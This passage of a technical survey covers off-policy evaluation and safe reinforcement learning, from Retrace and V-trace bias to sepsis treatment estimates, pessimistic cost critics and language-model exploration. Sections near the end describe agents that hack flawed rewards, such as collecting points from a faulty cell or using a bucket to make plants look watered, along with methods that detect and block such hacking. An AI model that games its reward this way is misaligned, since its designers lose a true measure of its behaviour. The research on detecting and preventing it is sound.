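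Retrace limits variance but converges more slowly than an update using the full ratios. With $\lambda = 1$, the trace is 1 after A and 0.2 after B, or 0.6 on average. The product of the traces never exceeds 1, compared with 357 for the full ratios, but an error ten steps away keeps only 0.6% of its influence on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound guarantees that the critic's error falls to 1% of its starting size within 19 rounds, compared with 44 for one-step updates. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) finds the same tradeoff for finite data, where capping the traces at 1 removes a factor in the variance that could grow exponentially but slows convergence.

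Retrace scored best on 30 of 60 Atari games. Tree-backup, an older method that uses the target policy's probabilities as traces and cuts them more heavily than Retrace does, scored best on 15. The proofs for Retrace assume that values are stored in a table, and for the version that learns from samples, they also assume that it keeps visiting every state and action. They do not cover neural networks, which may be why Retrace made little difference to the instability that Schäfer and colleagues saw when their two policies became less alike.

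### V-trace evaluates a different policy

Many actor-critic algorithms learn one value $V(s)$ for each state instead of one for each action. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, designed V-trace for such critics. Their system runs many copies of an agent in parallel while a central learner updates the policy, so the copies always act on a version that is slightly out of date. V-trace moves $V(s_t)$ towards

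$$v_t = V(s_t)+\sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\gamma^{k-t}\Big(\prod_{i=t}^{k-1}c_i\Big)\rho_k\big[r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)\big],$$

with two separate caps on the ratio, $\rho_k = \min(\bar\rho,\ \pi/\mu)$ and $c_i = \min(\bar c,\ \pi/\mu)$.

The cap $\bar c$ works like the one in Retrace and affects only the speed of learning. The cap $\bar\rho$ changes the answer. A state value says nothing about which action came next, so V-trace needs the ratio $\rho_k$ to turn the explorer's mix of actions into the target's, and a capped ratio does this only partly. In the one-step example with $\bar\rho = 1$, learning stops when the average correction is zero:

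$$0.5\times1\times(1-V) + 0.5\times0.2\times(0-V) = 0,$$

which gives $V = 0.5/0.6$, or about 0.83. That is the exact cost of a policy that picks A five times in six. Espeholt and colleagues show that V-trace in general converges to the value of the policy

$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a|s) = \frac{\min(\bar\rho\,\mu(a|s),\,\pi(a|s))}{\sum_b \min(\bar\rho\,\mu(b|s),\,\pi(b|s))}.$$

V-trace evaluates the target policy when $\bar\rho$ is at least 1.8, and the explorer, whose cost is 0.5, when $\bar\rho$ is at most 0.2. At $\bar\rho = 1$, a safety check using the V-trace estimate would correctly reject the target policy under a cost limit of 0.6 but wrongly accept it under a limit of 0.85, because its true cost is 0.9.

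The policy that V-trace evaluates can give an action a probability outside the range between the explorer's and the target's, although Espeholt and colleagues describe this policy as somewhere between the two. The estimated cost can also lie far outside the range between their costs. Suppose a robot can stay put at no cost, or move left or right at a cost of 1. The explorer and the target both stay put 50% of the time, but the explorer moves left 49% of the time and right 1%, while the target moves left 1% and right 49%. Both have an expected cost of 0.5. With $\bar\rho = 1$, V-trace evaluates a policy that stays put 96% of the time, and so estimates a cost of about 0.04.

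In *IMPALA* this bias is probably small, because the actors' policies lag the learner's by only a few updates. An explorer designed to differ from the deployed agent is a much harder case. A designer who uses V-trace for a cost critic should at least compute $\pi_{\bar\rho}$ in the dangerous states and compare it with the policy to be deployed.

### What reweighting cannot repair

All of these methods can only reweight what the data contain. Suppose the target policy picks action A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and the explorer never tries C, which has a cost of 100. The true expected cost is 1.9, but the weighted estimate converges to 0.9 as the explorer collects more trajectories, because none of them include C, which contributes the remaining 1.

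The explorer can satisfy the coverage condition by trying C very rarely, but the estimate will then be badly wrong for nearly every data set, even though it is right on average. If the explorer picks C once in 10,000 steps, the ratio is 100. About nine in ten data sets of 1,000 records will contain no example of C and give an estimate near 0.9. Most of the others will contain one example, which adds 10 to the estimate.

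The designer has to collect data on C or remove it from the target policy. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* does something like the second by building treatment policies from the treatments doctors choose most often. Raising the probability of switching treatments can still take the policy partly outside the data.

Wrong probabilities in the log are harder to notice. Suppose an explorer proposes A 90% of the time, a supervisor's overrides reduce this to 50%, and the log records the proposal probabilities. Every ratio is then 1, so the weights look perfect, but the estimated cost is 0.5 and the unsafe policy passes again. Small errors also compound. If the ratios are 10% too high at each step, a ten-step weight is 2.6 times its correct value.

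When people made the decisions, the probabilities used for reweighting have to be estimated with a model. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, point out that there is no widely accepted standard for judging such a model. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports that its estimated probabilities for a language-model health coach were off by about 16 percentage points on average for the choice of tool and 5 for the choice of style. The paper evaluates single turns and does not claim to give an unbiased value for a whole conversation.

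The explorer may also have acted on information that the log omits. Suppose a hazard is present half the time. A incurs a cost of 1 only when the hazard is present, and B never incurs a cost. The explorer can observe the hazard, and picks A when it is absent and B when it is present. The log therefore contains A and B equally often, with no costs and no record of the hazard. The deployed agent cannot observe the hazard and picks A 90% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.45, but the weighted estimate is zero. This error is due to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the action and its outcome. It is a particular danger when an explorer in a simulator has access to exact positions that the deployed agent's cameras cannot measure.

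Recording the hazard would expose the problem but not solve it. The log would show that the explorer never picked A near a hazard, which is an ordinary gap in coverage. No statistical test can confirm that a log includes every such factor, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) stress in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. In medicine the bias can go the other way. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so data that omit how sick they were can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

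### Estimates that rest on a handful of patients

Hospitals cannot experiment freely on patients, so researchers evaluate treatment policies using records of doctors' decisions. Gottesman and colleagues tested how well this works for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using data from 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The learned policy always gave the same treatment in the same state, so any patient whose doctors deviated from it even once received a weight of zero.

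Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even under a policy that copied the doctors' most common choice in every state, only 167 patients had a weight above zero. Never treating anyone was the best policy by one self-normalised estimate, but that estimate used only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

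Weaker checks were no better. Some researchers had plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a policy recommended and the dose the patient received, and took low mortality at a gap of zero as support for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues made the same plot for a random policy and a policy of never treating patients, and again found low mortality at a gap of zero.

Later work has improved the methods, but the shortage of usable records remains. Sun and Tang studied 18,377 intensive-care stays and used policies that leave some probability for the doctors' other choices, which avoids weights of zero. They measured the effective sample size,

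$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of records when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single record dominates. Policies with the smallest effective sample size had the highest estimated survival, close to 100%, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size grew. Only 5.9% of the patients died, so a handful of records will often contain no deaths. One policy scored 96.88, above the doctors' 94.09, with an effective sample size of 2.19. Shorter time steps made things worse because they add decisions: the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps.

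Effective sample size can also be small when episodes are short. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluated drug choices for 44,894 stroke patients with only two decisions each. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people, which Rhee attributes to the rarity of some treatments.

Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q evaluation, which trains a critic for the target policy instead of weighting outcomes. Rhee first estimated a small but statistically significant improvement over doctors (0.0101, p = 0.0002). After Rhee subtracted the part of the reward predicted by each patient's condition on admission, the estimated improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant. Both policies start from the same patients, so this subtraction should not change the true difference between them, and the drop suggests that the first estimate was wrong.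 However, the adjusted reward also left out separate terms for death and good recovery, which may explain part of the drop.

Language models face the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes sepsis treatments and a critic picks among them. The system's estimated value was 0.214 above the doctors' on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300, but the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients. A small network trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of just 2.46, because slight differences at each step multiply over a stay.

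Pei and colleagues used a doubly robust estimate, which starts from a critic's prediction and uses the weighted data only to correct errors in that prediction. With so few effective patients, the result depends heavily on the critic. The interval also treats the fitted models as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from training them. The estimate for one comparison policy was 1.136, higher than any policy could achieve.

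### Choosing an explorer that reduces variance

The designer can also reduce variance by changing the policy that collects the data. In theory, the best explorer for a single step chooses each action with probability proportional to the target policy's probability of that action times the size of its outcome. In the example, this explorer always picks A. Each record then has a ratio of 0.9 and a cost of 1, so a single record gives the target policy's exact expected cost, 0.9. Leaving out B doesn't bias the estimate because B has a cost of 0, but the designer would have to know that in advance.

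Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, apply this idea to whole episodes during training. Their behaviour policy is

$$\mu(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi(a|s)\sqrt{\hat q(s,a)},$$

where $\hat q(s,a)$ is the expected square of the return after action $a$. An extra critic learns $\hat q$, and the behaviour policy trains alongside the target. They prove that the resulting return estimates are unbiased and vary no more than estimates from the target policy's own data. The proof assumes an exact $\hat q$ and no clipping.

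In practice, Goodall and colleagues learned $\hat q$ and capped the ratios, usually at 1 or 1.5. They added the method to PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, and tested it on simulated robots with ten random seeds. With one pair of caps, the average final return rose from 1,106 to 1,690 for a four-legged robot and from 2,091 to 2,898 for a two-legged walker. In one of two versions of a running task, the return hardly changed, from 3,425 to 3,431.

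The method favours actions with large outcomes, and because it squares them, a large penalty counts as much as an equally large reward. If a designer used it to measure cost, the explorer would favour harmful actions. In the example, the zero-variance explorer has a cost of 1 at every step, twice that of the original explorer. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that earlier methods of this kind have no safety guarantee and could cause severe damage while collecting data. They derive the lowest-variance behaviour policy that satisfies a safety constraint, and prove that it still gives lower variance than running the target policy itself.

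That advantage disappears when the explorer's cost limit is well below the target's own cost. If the explorer in the example may pick A at most 60% of the time, the variance of a one-step estimate is at least 0.54, six times the 0.09 from running the target.

### Checking the weights

Anyone who reports a weighted estimate should also report the weights. Pei and colleagues give three measures for each policy they tested on 500 patients. They limited each ratio to between 1/20 and 20, and scaled the final weights to average 1.

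| Policy | Effective sample size | Largest weight | Clipped ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated policy of the doctors | 500 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Random treatment | 1.0 | 494.2 | 0.84% |
| Language model without fine-tuning | 2.1 | 316.7 | 88.89% |
| Language model with critic | 1.9 | 333.4 | 47.06% |

No single column is enough to judge the reweighting. Random treatment had hardly any clipped ratios, yet one patient accounted for 99% of the total weight. The doctors' perfect score is uninformative by itself, because comparing a policy with itself gives ratios of 1 even if the model of the doctors is poor.

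The effective sample size can also rise when the data are missing an important trajectory. In the ten-step example, a typical set of 1,000 trajectories that includes one run of ten As has an effective sample size of about 7. Without that run, the figure rises to about 26, although the data now lack the target policy's most common trajectory. The average weight reveals the gap, since it should be close to 1 and drops to about 0.65. Normalising the weights hides this drop, so the average has to be computed first.

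When estimating a safety cost, the share of the cost that clipped records carry matters more than the share of records clipped. In the example, a cap of 1 clips half the records, and those records carry all of the cost. Loosening the cap raises the estimate from 0.5 at a cap of 1 to 0.75 at 1.5 and 0.9 at 1.8, which shows that clipping was lowering it. An estimate that keeps rising as the cap loosens is not yet reliable enough to compare with a limit.

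None of these measures has an agreed threshold, and none replaces the confidence bound that a release decision needs. Rhee asks for an effective sample size of at least 10% of the records, while Sun and Tang set their cut-offs by hand. In the ten-step example, a target policy that picked A 75% of the time would barely pass Rhee's test, with an effective sample size of about 107 out of 1,000.

Pei and colleagues enforced a similar standard at a second hospital site. They blended each policy with the doctors' estimated policy until the effective sample size was at least 10%, no patient held more than 10% of the weight, and no ratio needed clipping. The resulting estimate applies to the blend, so a hospital relying on it would have to deploy the blend.

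## Learning reward and cost estimates from exploratory data

A critic can use records that importance weighting would throw away. It learns from single transitions, so an episode in which the explorer departed from the target policy still contributes all its steps. Training draws stored transitions $(s,a,r,c,s')$ from the replay buffer and moves each estimate towards a target:

$$Q_r(s,a)\;\to\; r+\gamma\,Q_r(s',a'),\qquad Q_c(s,a)\;\to\; c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s').$$

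The next action $a'$ comes from the target policy, as in Retrace's error term, so no importance ratio is needed. But the update target then includes the critic's estimate for an action the exploration policy may never have taken. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

### The deadly triad

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so correcting one estimate changes many others, whereas each estimate in a table can change independently. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad" because together they can make value estimates grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) illustrates the problem with a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997).

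Every reward in the example is zero, so both states have a true value of zero. The critic has a single weight $w$ and estimates the first state at $w$ and the second at $2w$. The first state leads to the second, and learning from that move changes the weight by

$$\Delta w=\alpha(\gamma\cdot 2w-w)=\alpha(2\gamma-1)\,w .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and a learning rate of $\alpha=0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. A weight that starts at 1 reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. Raising the first estimate towards the second raises the second by twice as much, so the gap keeps widening.

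On-policy data would prevent this. The second state almost always leads back to itself, so an agent following the policy visits it many times for each visit to the first. Each update there multiplies $w$ by 0.96, and together these updates shrink the weight to zero. If an explorer's data contain the two states equally often, the weight still grows by 3.7% with each pair of updates.

When the agent has no choice of action, every importance ratio is 1, so importance ratios cannot help. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* separate two difficulties of off-policy learning. The easy one is correcting the targets, which Retrace does. The harder one is that the exploration policy also determines which states the critic learns from.

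The slides also state that any two parts of the triad are harmless without the third, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says that two may be enough to cause instability.

In practice, neural networks behave better than the example suggests. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of deep Q-learning on each of 57 Atari games. Rewards were at most 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, estimates passed 100 in 61% of runs. They frequently rose above a million but usually came back down, and none grew without bound.

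Runs were much more stable with a target network, an occasionally updated copy of the critic that supplies the targets. In the two-state example, a target network only slows the growth. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved that a modified version converges with a penalty on large weights, but their proof covers linear critics, not deep networks.

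A temporary explosion in the critic's estimates can still do damage if an explorer or a safety filter relies on them at that moment. The worst cases are easy to detect. If the cost per step lies between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, any estimate of the discounted total cost below 0 or above 100 must be wrong.

### Extrapolation error

Estimates can also settle on plausible but wrong values. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for error in a value target caused by actions missing from the data. Suppose the car in a log only ever brakes in a certain situation, and braking there is worth 5 points. The critic has no data on steering there and estimates its value at 8 points, although the true value is 2. Q-learning uses the higher estimate and propagates it to earlier states. The agent could discover the mistake by trying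 to steer, but it can't do that when it learns only from a fixed log.

The same paper proposed BCQ (Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning), which trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions and limits the critic to actions that model proposes. This limit would rule out steering. The gains were limited at first. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when the data came from a single behaviour policy, existing methods for fixed data sets failed to outperform that policy.

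Kumar, Zhou and colleagues took a different approach in 2020 with CQL (Conservative Q-Learning). CQL leaves every action available but adds a penalty to the critic's training loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D(s)}\,Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the data set, $D(s)$ is the distribution of recorded actions in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is now the weight of the penalty. In the car example, the penalty pushes the estimate for steering down from 8 and the estimate for braking up from 5. The push weakens as steering loses its lead.

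### The tandem experiment

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much it matters that an agent gathers its own data. They trained pairs of deep Q-learning agents on 57 Atari games. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive agent had the same network design and learned from the same batches in the same order, but played only in tests. At the start, the two agents differed only in their random weights.

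The passive agents generally did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair preferred different actions in more than 75% of the recorded states, on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent also increasingly overestimated some values.

When the passive agent learned from the active agent's targets, the overestimation disappeared but most of the performance gap remained, so bootstrapping was not the main cause of the gap. In a harsher test, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on data from the original's continued play. Although the copy started out as skilled as the original, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

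The copy collapsed even when it learned by supervised regression on the returns that the frozen agent obtained. Its predictions became accurate on the recorded actions, but it misjudged the rare ones and then chose some of them. A cost critic could fail in the same way, so a low prediction error on the explorer's log is weak evidence that the deployed agent will be safe.

More random actions by the active agent narrowed the gap, which supports the view that poor coverage caused it. A larger replay buffer mostly delayed the decline, and extra training on the same data made it worse. Adding data from the passive agent's own play helped most. The gap shrank substantially when this data made up 10% to 20% of the training data, and disappeared when it made up half.

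A deployed agent that never gathers data must learn from data another agent collected, like the passive agents in the tandem experiment. The retrained policy in Mark and colleagues' OOO method is in this situation, which is why the method used a pessimistic algorithm. The tandem experiment's passive agents were trained without one, and they learned from a player that followed a narrow routine rather than exploring deliberately. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out passive learning, but it shows that data good enough to train one agent can be inadequate for another.

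### What later work found

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that the passive agent's internal features collapsed to a lower rank, meaning that fewer of them carried independent information. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) found a related effect in groups of agents that explore differently and share their data. Individual members did worse than an agent trained alone because so little of the shared data was their own. Neither a larger buffer nor a smaller group reliably solved the problem.

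Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the tandem test on 31 tasks, mostly simulated robots, with agents that learn a model of the environment and practise inside it. Passive agents again tended to do worse. In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The cells on its route had a median of 650 visits in its data, compared with 37 for the cells the tandem agent wandered through. Passive agents did even worse when given only the later, more skilled half of the recordings.

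Passive agents trained on purely exploratory data matched the ordinary active agent in some tasks but performed much worse in two difficult ones, where much of the exploration was irrelevant to the task. In one of the difficult tasks, an explorer that pursued both novelty and the task produced better data.

Passive agents could also recover by collecting a little data themselves. Chen and colleagues let a passive agent do this whenever its model's prediction error in test runs was more than 1.35 times its error on the recorded data. The agent matched the active agent's performance, and the data it added averaged about 6% of the data set. However, measuring the error in test runs requires letting the partly trained agent act every few thousand steps.

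### Why cost estimates should err on the high side

A pessimistic estimate is low for rewards but high for costs, because an agent that underestimates a cost may take a dangerous action.

Suppose five actions each have a true expected cost of 12, the limit is 10, and a critic estimates the costs at 9, 11, 12, 13 and 15. The errors average zero, but a policy that applies the limit to these estimates picks the action estimated at 9, whose true expected cost is 2 over the limit. With more actions, the lowest estimate is usually further below the true cost. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, the lowest of five estimates would average about 9.7, and the lowest of 100 would average about 7.

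Applying CQL to costs without modification would make this worse, because CQL lowers the estimates of actions missing from the data, so untried actions would look safe. For a cost critic, the designer has to reverse the sign of the penalty.

Another remedy is to train two critics of each kind and use the lower reward estimate and the higher cost estimate. If the second cost critic estimates 13 for the action that the first put at 9, the policy rejects it. This helps less when both critics learn from the same sparse data and make the same mistake. Caution can also rule out harmless actions. For example, raising every cost estimate by 3 would forbid one with a true cost of 8. ORAC's explorer deliberately overestimates reward and underestimates cost, so the deployed agent should not inherit its estimates.

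### Remembering unsafe states

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' cost estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes for two established methods, *Constrained Policy Optimization* and a Lagrangian algorithm. Both methods consistently underestimated cost during training. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that underestimation was the main obstacle for COX-Q when costs were rare.

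Their own method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them:

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance from the current state to the $i$-th of its nearest neighbours in memory, after a compression that roughly preserves distances. With one neighbour, the extra cost is 1 at a distance of 0 and about 0.3 at a distance of 0.1, before rescaling. The cost critic learns from $c+\beta c^I$, and the weight $\beta$ rises when the critic has been underestimating and falls when it has been overestimating.

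MICE significantly reduced violations during training while earning rewards comparable to those of existing methods. But it can only make an agent avoid dangers like those already in its memory. It also sets the weight $\beta$ by comparing estimates with the costs the current policy incurs, which a purely passive learner cannot observe. A designer could fill the memory with an explorer's simulated crashes, but would need another way to set $\beta$.

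### Feasible states and remaining budgets

Another group of methods estimates whether the agent can still avoid a violation. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but it will if it needs 25 metres to stop and has no room to swerve. Its current state is safe but infeasible, meaning no policy can prevent a violation from there.

To find such states, a critic can learn the worst violation on the best available path,

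$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t),$$

where $h$ is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. A state is feasible if $V_h^*(s)\le 0$. Unlike an average cost, this worst case does not let a long safe stretch make up for one collision.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, a method that learns this hazard critic from a fixed data set. FOCAL trains the policy to seek reward in states it estimates to be feasible and to reduce the violation elsewhere, keeping the policy close to the recorded actions in both cases. It uses the higher of two hazard estimates and the lower of two reward estimates, and samples actions less widely when danger is near. On DSRL, a standard benchmark for safe offline learning, FOCAL met the constraints on every task evaluated, with rewards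 comparable to or higher than those of other methods.

Many applications tolerate some cost, and a rule against any violation is too strict for them. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, instead give the policy a budget $\delta$ and let it choose only among actions with

$$Q_c^*(s,a)\le\delta,$$

where $Q_c^*$ is the lowest expected future cost after that action. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that has spent 7 of its 10 points can't take an action that will cost at least 4 more. One trained policy can serve any starting budget. In a random environment, simply subtracting past costs is not enough to guarantee the limit on average, so they derive a different update for that case.

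BCRL matched or outperformed earlier methods on DSRL while staying safe. The evaluation also included ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, using historical records of vessel movements because a ship can't safely learn by trial and error there.

Both methods handle safety separately from reward, which makes training more stable than constantly adjusting a penalty. They still depend on a learned minimum, which noise biases downwards. In the five-action example, a budget of 10 would admit the same action with a true cost of 12. A shield with a formal guarantee could block that action, but it would need a reliable model of the environment.

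### Learning about danger from a safe log

Safe exploration gives a cost critic too few unsafe examples to learn from. If a supervisor stops a robot each time it approaches a wall, every cost in the log is zero, and a critic trained on the log learns that driving towards walls is safe.

Recordings of an explorer's simulated crashes can fill the gap if they resemble real ones. For cases without such recordings, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose PROCO in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data*. PROCO uses a language model to turn a written description of the danger into a cost function, with instructions to be stricter than the description requires. It then checks that the function flags every available real violation (at most 100 transitions) and neither too many nor too few of the safe records.

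PROCO next learns a model of the environment from the safe log and simulates short continuations from recorded states. It uses the simulated paths that end in a violation to train a feasibility critic. The strict cost function helps because a path reaches a forbidden state sooner, before the model's errors accumulate. On simulated robot tasks with only safe recordings, adding PROCO to existing algorithms improved their safety performance by more than 400%.

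The method relies on assumptions where evidence is missing. The environment model has to predict what happens near a collision after learning only from data that end before one occurs. The written description also has to mention the hazard. If it omits that a floor is slippery when wet, PROCO will not generate accidents on wet floors, and its checks won't reveal the omission if the real violations include no such accident.

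### Staying close in actions or in states

FOCAL, PROCO and many other methods keep the new policy's actions close to those in the data. However, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) show in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* that two policies can choose nearly the same actions and still reach very different states. In their example, a car on a coastal road can go off a cliff after one sharp turn that hardly changes its overall mix of actions.

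Suppose a safe driver has a one-in-a-million chance of turning towards the edge at each step, and a new policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of going over rises from 0.1% to 63%, yet the KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.006 per step. On a straight inland road, raising the probability of gentle acceleration from 10% to 50% may harm nobody, but it gives a divergence of about 0.51, which is 86 times as large. A limit on divergence strict enough to rule out the dangerous policy would therefore also rule out the change in acceleration.

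Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this conflict can be arbitrarily severe. In some environments, a policy with an almost undetectable difference in actions loses nearly all the achievable reward, while any optimal policy requires an enormous difference. They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that it spends in each state taking each action:

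$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

For any reward between 0 and 1, the average reward per step of two policies, discounted in the same way, differs by at most

$$\sum_{s,a}\big|\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big| .$$

The same bound applies to costs, including harms that no one has written down. If the safe policy's average cost is 0.01 per step and the sum above is 0.02, the new policy's average cost is at most 0.03.

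In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests with flawed rewards, limiting the difference in occupancy led to better results on the true objective in every environment than limiting the difference in actions. The difference in occupancy was also a more accurate sign that a policy was exploiting the flaw.

However, measuring occupancy normally requires running the new policy in a simulator or a good model, and the algorithm estimates the difference in occupancy with another neural network. The car example also works partly because a wrecked car stays wrecked. If the car restarted after each fall and fell once in 100 drives of 1,000 steps, it would spend only about one step in 100,000 falling. The bound would still hold, but it would rule out such rare accidents only if the permitted difference were tiny.

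### Checking a transition before learning from it

All of these methods accept the recorded rewards as they are. If an explorer finds a way to earn reward that the designer never intended, the deployed agent can learn the same behavior from the explorer's records. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) screens each transition individually for this behavior.

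When a new transition has an unexpected reward, MCVL makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains one copy with the transition and the other without it, for the same number of updates. It then simulates both copies and scores them with the current agent's reward model and critic, which stay fixed during the comparison. MCVL adds the transition to the replay buffer only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

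In one test, an agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points each time the agent steps on it, and collecting those points repeatedly moves the box down. The agent first learns in a version without the fault that moving the box up is worthwhile. The copy then trained on the faulty reward neglects moving the box up and scores lower, so MCVL rejects the transition. In a variant where collecting the points does not interfere with the task, MCVL accepts every transition.

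Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten seeds each. The ordinary algorithms learned to exploit the flaws. MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, even though it had no access to that reward.

MCVL needs initial data in which the agent does not exploit flaws in the reward. Random behaviour provided such data in the robot tasks, but the gridworlds required a separate version of the environment without the flaw. In a task where a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, MCVL also needed a model that tracked the plants' real condition.

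If the scores are within $\varepsilon$ of the true returns, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. With scores off by up to 3 points, a transition that lowers the true return by 6 points could pass. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so such losses could add up. MCVL runs its comparison only when a reward is surprising, so a dangerous action with an ordinary reward enters the buffer unchecked, and the agent still needs a cost critic. MCVL discards the transitions it rejects, so a designer has to save any that the cost critic could use.

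## Passing an exploring language model's solutions to a separate student

MCVL has to train two copies of an agent to decide whether to accept one transition. When the agent is a language model solving problems with known answers, a short program can instead screen each finished solution for correctness before the deployed model learns from it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks of this kind, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the reward is typically zero until the response ends. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of $G$ solutions to each problem and compares their rewards:

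$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

If two of eight solutions are correct and earn 1 point each, the correct ones get a weight of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. DAPO, a widely used variant, lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, but it can still reinforce only what the model writes.

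This matters most for hard problems. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR raised accuracy on easier questions but lowered it on the hardest ones, so the range of problems a model could solve did not grow.

A novelty bonus could widen the search, but training with it changes the same weights that store the model's other knowledge. A model can lose most of its history and geography and still get a perfect score in mathematics, so a mathematics reward neither detects nor repairs the loss. Narrow rewards can cause this forgetting even without a bonus. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on reasoning rewards alone, and its performance on a perception task fell by 7%. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, but they point out that it covers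 only the current task's prompts, so it does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities.

### How Exploration-Distillation works

Punjwani and Goldblum propose giving exploration its own copy of the model. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, which they present in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, starts an explorer and a student from the same checkpoint. The explorer trains with DAPO on the reward

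$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}}\,\mathbf 1[\text{correct}] + r_{\text{long}} .$$

Here $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 or −1, and $r_{\text{long}}$ is a penalty of up to 1 point for solutions close to the length limit. The novelty term comes from applying random network distillation to the model's activations while it processes the solution.

Only correct solutions receive the bonus, so a correct solution gets at least 0 points and an incorrect one at most −1, whatever the value of $\lambda$. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus to every solution, training became unstable because the explorer could get reward for writing nonsense that was novel.

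Even this restricted bonus can make some correct solutions less likely. Suppose 15 of 16 solutions are correct and the bonus adds an average of 0.2 points to each correct one. The group's average reward is then about 1.06. A familiar correct solution with no bonus earns 1 point, so training makes it less likely because its reward is below average. This effect is tolerable in an exploring model but not in a model that people will use.

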